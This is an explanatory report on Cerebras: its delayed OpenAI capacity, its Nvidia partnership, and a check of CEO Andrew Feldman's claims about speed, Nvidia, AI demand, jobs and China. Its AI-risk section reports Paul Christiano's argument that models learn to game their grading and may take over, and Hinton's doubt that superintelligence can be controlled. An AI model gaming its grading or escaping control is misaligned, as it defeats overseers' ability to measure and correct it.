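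OpenAI's first capacity was also running late. Feldman blamed delays in data center contracts, Sina Finance (2026) reported. Customers can sign contracts for billions of dollars of computing, but Cerebras can only count the money as revenue once the machines are running. Its managers have repeatedly forecast that revenue will triple in 2027, to roughly $3 billion, which will be hard to achieve if data centers keep opening late.

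### Working with Nvidia

On December 1, 2026, Cerebras announced a multiyear partnership with Nvidia, the rival it had spent a decade trying to beat. The two companies will split inference between their machines. A language model first processes the user's whole request, then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nvidia's GPUs will process the request and send the intermediate results over a fast network to Cerebras systems, which will generate the answer. Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate the two.

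Nvidia said the combination would produce more fast tokens for the same electricity, which matters to a company short of data center space. It was due in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026, and some customers had already begun installing it in their data centers. Plans for 2027 cover the next generations of both companies' machines, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5.

Prior (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that Nvidia is better off supplying half of the equipment than losing the whole sale. The agreement confirms that Cerebras's chip does something that Nvidia's customers want and that GPUs do less well. It also means that the founders' purpose-built processor will share the work with the kind of adapted graphics chip they had bet against.

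BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) reported the gain near the day's high, and the shares closed up 17.29%, according to Yicai (2026). Three days later they fell almost 18%, erasing most of their gain since the Nvidia announcement, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its target for the fourth quarter. OpenAI had provided 34% of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter, and a weaker OpenAI might not be able to pay for everything it has ordered.

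## What does Feldman argue in public, and how well do his claims hold up?

Feldman often speaks at conferences and on podcasts about Nvidia, China, jobs and the dangers of AI, as well as his own products. He has money at stake in nearly all of these subjects. His Cerebras shares were worth just over $1 billion on December 4, 2026.

### Speed

"How big is the market for slow search? Zero," Feldman told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in May 2026, the month Cerebras went public. He thinks there is no market for slow AI either, and he said Cerebras was 15 times faster than the fastest GPU (transcript in StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip*, 2026). On the 20VC podcast that month, he called speed the product itself and predicted that Cerebras's lead would grow, according to a Chinese version of the interview, Huxiu's *AI数据中心永远不够用* (2026).

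Cerebras's speed comes mainly from its memory. A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In the simplest kind of model, the processor must read all the weights from memory to produce each token, and each token depends on the one before. GPUs keep the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor, while Cerebras keeps them on the wafer, in a much faster kind of memory that takes up more space.

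A model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A GPU package that reads 8 terabytes a second needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for one user. The WSE-3 reads 21 petabytes a second, which is 2,625 times as much. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so the model needs four wafers, each holding about a quarter of its layers. Each token's calculation passes through the four wafers in turn, and reading all the weights takes 6.7 microseconds. If nothing else took any time, Cerebras could produce 150,000 tokens a second.

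In practice, Xie and colleagues put the speed of OpenAI's Codex-Spark, a small model that runs on Cerebras, at up to 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, each token takes 500 microseconds, and reading the weights in the example would take little more than 1% of that time. Extra memory bandwidth does not shorten the other steps. The arithmetic alone would take about 9 microseconds at the wafer's full rated speed. The model must also work through its layers in order, and the cores must exchange results before each new step. Results then have to cross from one wafer to the next over comparatively slow connections.

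GPUs can also generate much more than 57 tokens a second. If eight of them each hold an eighth of every layer, they read their shares at the same time, and the limit rises to 457. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes raises it to about 1,830, at some risk to accuracy. The GPUs lose part of this gain because they have to combine their results at every layer.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, has measured the difference. Cerebras published one of the firm's results in May 2025, and *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) reported another a year later. The two GPU speeds for Kimi K2.6 in the table are calculated from the ratios Miller gives.

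| Model | Cerebras (tokens per second) | GPU system | GPU speed | Cerebras's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | 2,522 | Eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 1,038 | 2.4 times |
| Kimi K2.6, 2026 | 981 | Fastest GPU provider | about 146 | 6.7 times |
| Kimi K2.6, 2026 | 981 | Average GPU provider | about 43 | 23 times |

So Cerebras was faster in both tests, but not 15 times faster than the best GPU system. The claim in the prospectus, "up to 15 times faster" for many workloads, is more careful than Feldman's. By July 2026 he was claiming "10, 15, 20, 30 times faster than GPUs," according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference speed gives Cerebras edge in AI infrastructure* (2026). Those numbers make sense only as a comparison with typical GPU services.

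His prediction of a growing lead is also doubtful. The WSE-3 has only 10% more memory than the WSE-2, because this kind of memory has almost stopped shrinking. Xie and colleagues expect the next Cerebras system to run faster but have no more memory.

Feldman admits that GPUs are very cheap for slow tokens. A GPU can read the weights once and use them for many users' tokens, so with 50 users the single GPU in the example could produce up to 2,850 tokens a second in total. Serving many users at once requires memory for each user's conversation, and Cerebras has little to spare. Xie and colleagues calculate that the price of 24 Cerebras systems, with about 1 terabyte of on-wafer memory between them, would buy five Nvidia racks with 100 terabytes. They conclude that Cerebras is faster for each user, but GPUs have higher total output.

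Feldman says fast tokens are "vastly less expensive" on Cerebras than on GPUs. That may be true at speeds GPUs can barely reach, but public prices aren't enough to tell. Artificial Analysis lists a blended price of $0.39 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras, and an earlier page from the same firm lists the model's speed there as about 1,700 tokens a second. Cerebras says it charges more than the median GPU cloud for this model, but less than twice as much, for 16 times the speed.

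In late October 2026, gpt-oss-120b was also the only model Artificial Analysis listed for Cerebras. It accepts requests of up to about 131,000 tokens. In a sample of 432,000 requests, mostly from coding tools, Xie and colleagues found that almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens.

Some customers will pay a lot for speed. Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis, which Xie and colleagues write for, spent 80% of its AI budget on this faster version in April 2026. But AI companies also sell slower service at a discount, so the market for slow AI is not zero.

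Feldman's argument is stronger for agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He says a company whose agents do three times as much work in 20 minutes will beat its rivals. Faster token generation helps an agent less when it also has to wait for other things. If an agent spends half its time generating tokens and half running tests, generating tokens 15 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.9 times as fast.

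### Nvidia

Feldman criticized Nvidia for years before becoming its partner. In March 2025 he told 20VC that a GPU is only 5% or 7% busy during most inference, according to a transcript on Podchaser (2025). That October, 20VC's *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025) listed among its topics his claim that Nvidia was showing signs of running out of ideas.

On Odd Lots, Feldman said that CUDA, the Nvidia software that many people think keeps customers from switching to other chips, plays "no role whatsoever in inference." He also said that two of the three leading AI models don't use it at all. Google does train and run its models on its own chips, but in the same answer Feldman said that Anthropic runs its models partly on GPUs, which normally means using CUDA. Cerebras's new joint service with Nvidia also uses GPUs to process each request.

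On December 7, 2026, six days after the two companies announced that service, Feldman spoke at a Fortune conference. The interviewer asked whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had become a national security risk. "Can we talk about something else?" Feldman replied, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*. He called Huang "the most successful entrepreneur in our history." The partnership can't explain all of this praise, because in May he had already called Huang one of the great chief executives of the era. It more likely explains why he avoided the security question, since he used to criticize Nvidia on that subject.

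### Is AI a bubble?

Feldman argued on 20VC that railroad and fiber-optic companies built far ahead of demand, while AI companies are "building behind demand" (Podcast Digest, *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs*, 2026). His evidence was the backlog of orders at Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. He had called demand "not speculative" on the day Cerebras's shares began trading (Nolan and Goldman, *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*, 2026). In December he spoke of a "demand-led rally."

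Cerebras has more orders than it can fill. But essentially all of its backlog at the end of 2025 came from OpenAI, according to Xie and colleagues, and OpenAI has also lent it $1 billion. The backlog therefore mostly reflects how much computing OpenAI expects to need and be able to pay for.

Feldman himself gave another reason for doubt when he said that Nvidia had "funded and backstopped" newer cloud companies to create competitors for the established ones, and that the newer companies' dependence on Nvidia was "probably not healthy." When a chip maker helps pay for its customers' purchases, their orders are weaker evidence of demand from people who use AI.

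He also praised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for ordering computing capacity early. He said companies that waited had to take what was left, such as the older chips that Anthropic rented from Elon Musk. (Huxiu and Podcast Digest name OpenAI as the renter, but the topic list in 20VC's *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026) names Anthropic.) Ordering early is good for a single company, but if every company does it, some will order more than they need for fear of running short, and the backlogs will overstate demand.

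### AI risk and regulation

Feldman thinks warnings about AI get so much attention that people overlook its benefits. At TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2026, he said people should hear more about its promise, such as making cancer far more treatable. He agreed that powerful technologies are dangerous in the hands of "bad people" and said, "We have to regulate it reasonably." *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* (Mullick, 2026) does not mention any specific rule that Feldman would support.

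He was harsher at the Fortune conference in December. Some people in the industry, "particularly on the model side," he said, "shouldn't be allowed to talk in public" because they only scare people. He didn't name anyone, and it sounded more like exasperation than a proposal to silence them. He said that talk of AI killing all jobs or destroying humanity has led many communities to believe that data centers are bad.

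Feldman offered little evidence that the warnings have this effect. Mullick lists residents' concerns as electricity, infrastructure and effects on the local area, and people can worry about all of these without believing that AI threatens humanity. Feldman also blames the builders, saying they were worse than the fracking industry at making friends in towns. If he is right about that, towns had reason to object regardless of what AI developers were saying.

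Whether the warnings are true is a separate question. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he is unlikely to be promoting a company's model. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported both speeches.

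Feldman's reported remarks don't answer Christiano's argument, because he talks about people misusing AI, while Christiano is worried about what AI systems might do on their own. Better cancer treatment would make AI more valuable, but it would not make a takeover less likely. To rebut Christiano, Feldman would need to show that training does not teach models to cheat, or that developers can reliably catch and correct the cheating.

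Huang has gone further than Feldman, putting the chance of doomsday at 0% and suggesting that AI leaders who warn of it have ulterior motives, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Chip sellers such as Feldman have an obvious motive of their own for playing down the danger.

Some of the industry's most powerful executives also give these warnings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for slower AI development, while Huang said, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Altman backed Amodei's call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), although his company, OpenAI, is by far the largest source of Cerebras's orders.

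In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Feldman could accept these proposals as reasonable regulation, and they might do Cerebras little harm, because its main business is now inference. Feldman has a more direct financial interest in stopping the backlash against data centers.

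### Data centers and local opposition

Feldman told 20VC that local opposition was blocking about 40% of approved data centers. Huxiu gives no source for the figure, so it is best treated as his estimate. He said the industry had been too secretive and that most towns would agree if builders explained the benefits and paid for the infrastructure they needed.

His example is a small Texas town where Cerebras will be a tenant. He says he called the mayor and offered to tell the builder to stop if the town didn't want the project, and the mayor answered, "Of course we want it." Feldman then asked the builder to give the high school a football field and pay its power bill for ten years. The story shows what a builder can offer, but it is Feldman's own account and doesn't establish what residents other than the mayor wanted.

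Local opposition is also only one cause of the delays in Cerebras's deliveries to OpenAI. "I'm not aware of any data center project that's running on time," Feldman said in December. He mentioned problems that local support would not fix: late turbines and switches, and projects in Wyoming that had to fly in electricians from Denver.

He also described data centers as just "buildings with power coming into them." Neighbors worry about that power, among other things, and Cerebras's equipment needs a lot of it. Xie and colleagues report that the company's Oklahoma site has a large chiller plant because the machines need water at about 21 degrees Celsius. Nvidia's comparable racks can take water at up to 45 degrees, so their operators can more often cool it with outside air.

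### Jobs

On 20VC, Feldman estimated that AI causes only 5% to 10% of layoffs. He said that in most of the others, companies are correcting for hiring too many people after the pandemic and using AI as the excuse. Executives do have a reason to prefer that excuse, since it makes them look modern instead of careless. But he gave no data for his estimate, and it would be hard to check because companies seldom have to prove why they cut a job.

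Even an accurate count of layoffs would leave out part of AI's effect, because a firm can stop hiring junior accountants without laying anybody off. Feldman himself expects more disruption. On Odd Lots he said that lawyers and accountants were under threat, and that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would find it "very easy" to "chew through" such work. He also expects AI to create jobs, as computer networks once created the job of chief information officer. His low estimate covers layoffs so far, so it doesn't contradict these predictions, but it is little help in predicting the next few years.

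### China and the Gulf

Feldman has argued for years that American companies should not help China get advanced AI chips. In November 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned chips to fit under US export limits, he said the company had "armed China single-handedly." He called looking for loopholes in such rules "un-American," according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras Boss Calls Nvidia ‘Un-American’ for Sanctions-Swerving GPUs* (2023). In May 2026 he told 20VC that China's military would inevitably use the most advanced chips, and that this would make any future American military action costlier. On Odd Lots he called China an "industrial enemy" and said he was "okay" with losing some markets.

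Huang believes the United States is better off if the whole world, including China, builds its AI on American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. By May 2026 the US government had approved licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, and Huang said China already had more than enough computing for its own security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026). If so, limits on chip sales to China would achieve little. But an expert at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that leading AI needs very large numbers of such chips and that China is not very good at making them, which supports Feldman's view. Feldman accepts that there are good arguments on both sides.

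Export limits on China did Cerebras very little harm because it did no business there even before the rules, while Nvidia has a great deal to lose. Feldman was less willing to accept limits elsewhere. According to Briefly's *Cerebras CEO blasts US trade policy, scores IBM customer win*, he opposed the "diffusion rule," a Biden administration plan to restrict AI chip sales to many more countries. These included the United Arab Emirates, the source of most of Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

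One can reasonably argue for treating the Emirates differently from China, since they are an American partner and China is a rival. Feldman also said in May that all the machines Cerebras had deployed for G42 were in the United States, and that some would soon be deployed in Toronto. This keeps the chips away from anyone who might pass them on to China, but it does not by itself control who uses them over the internet.
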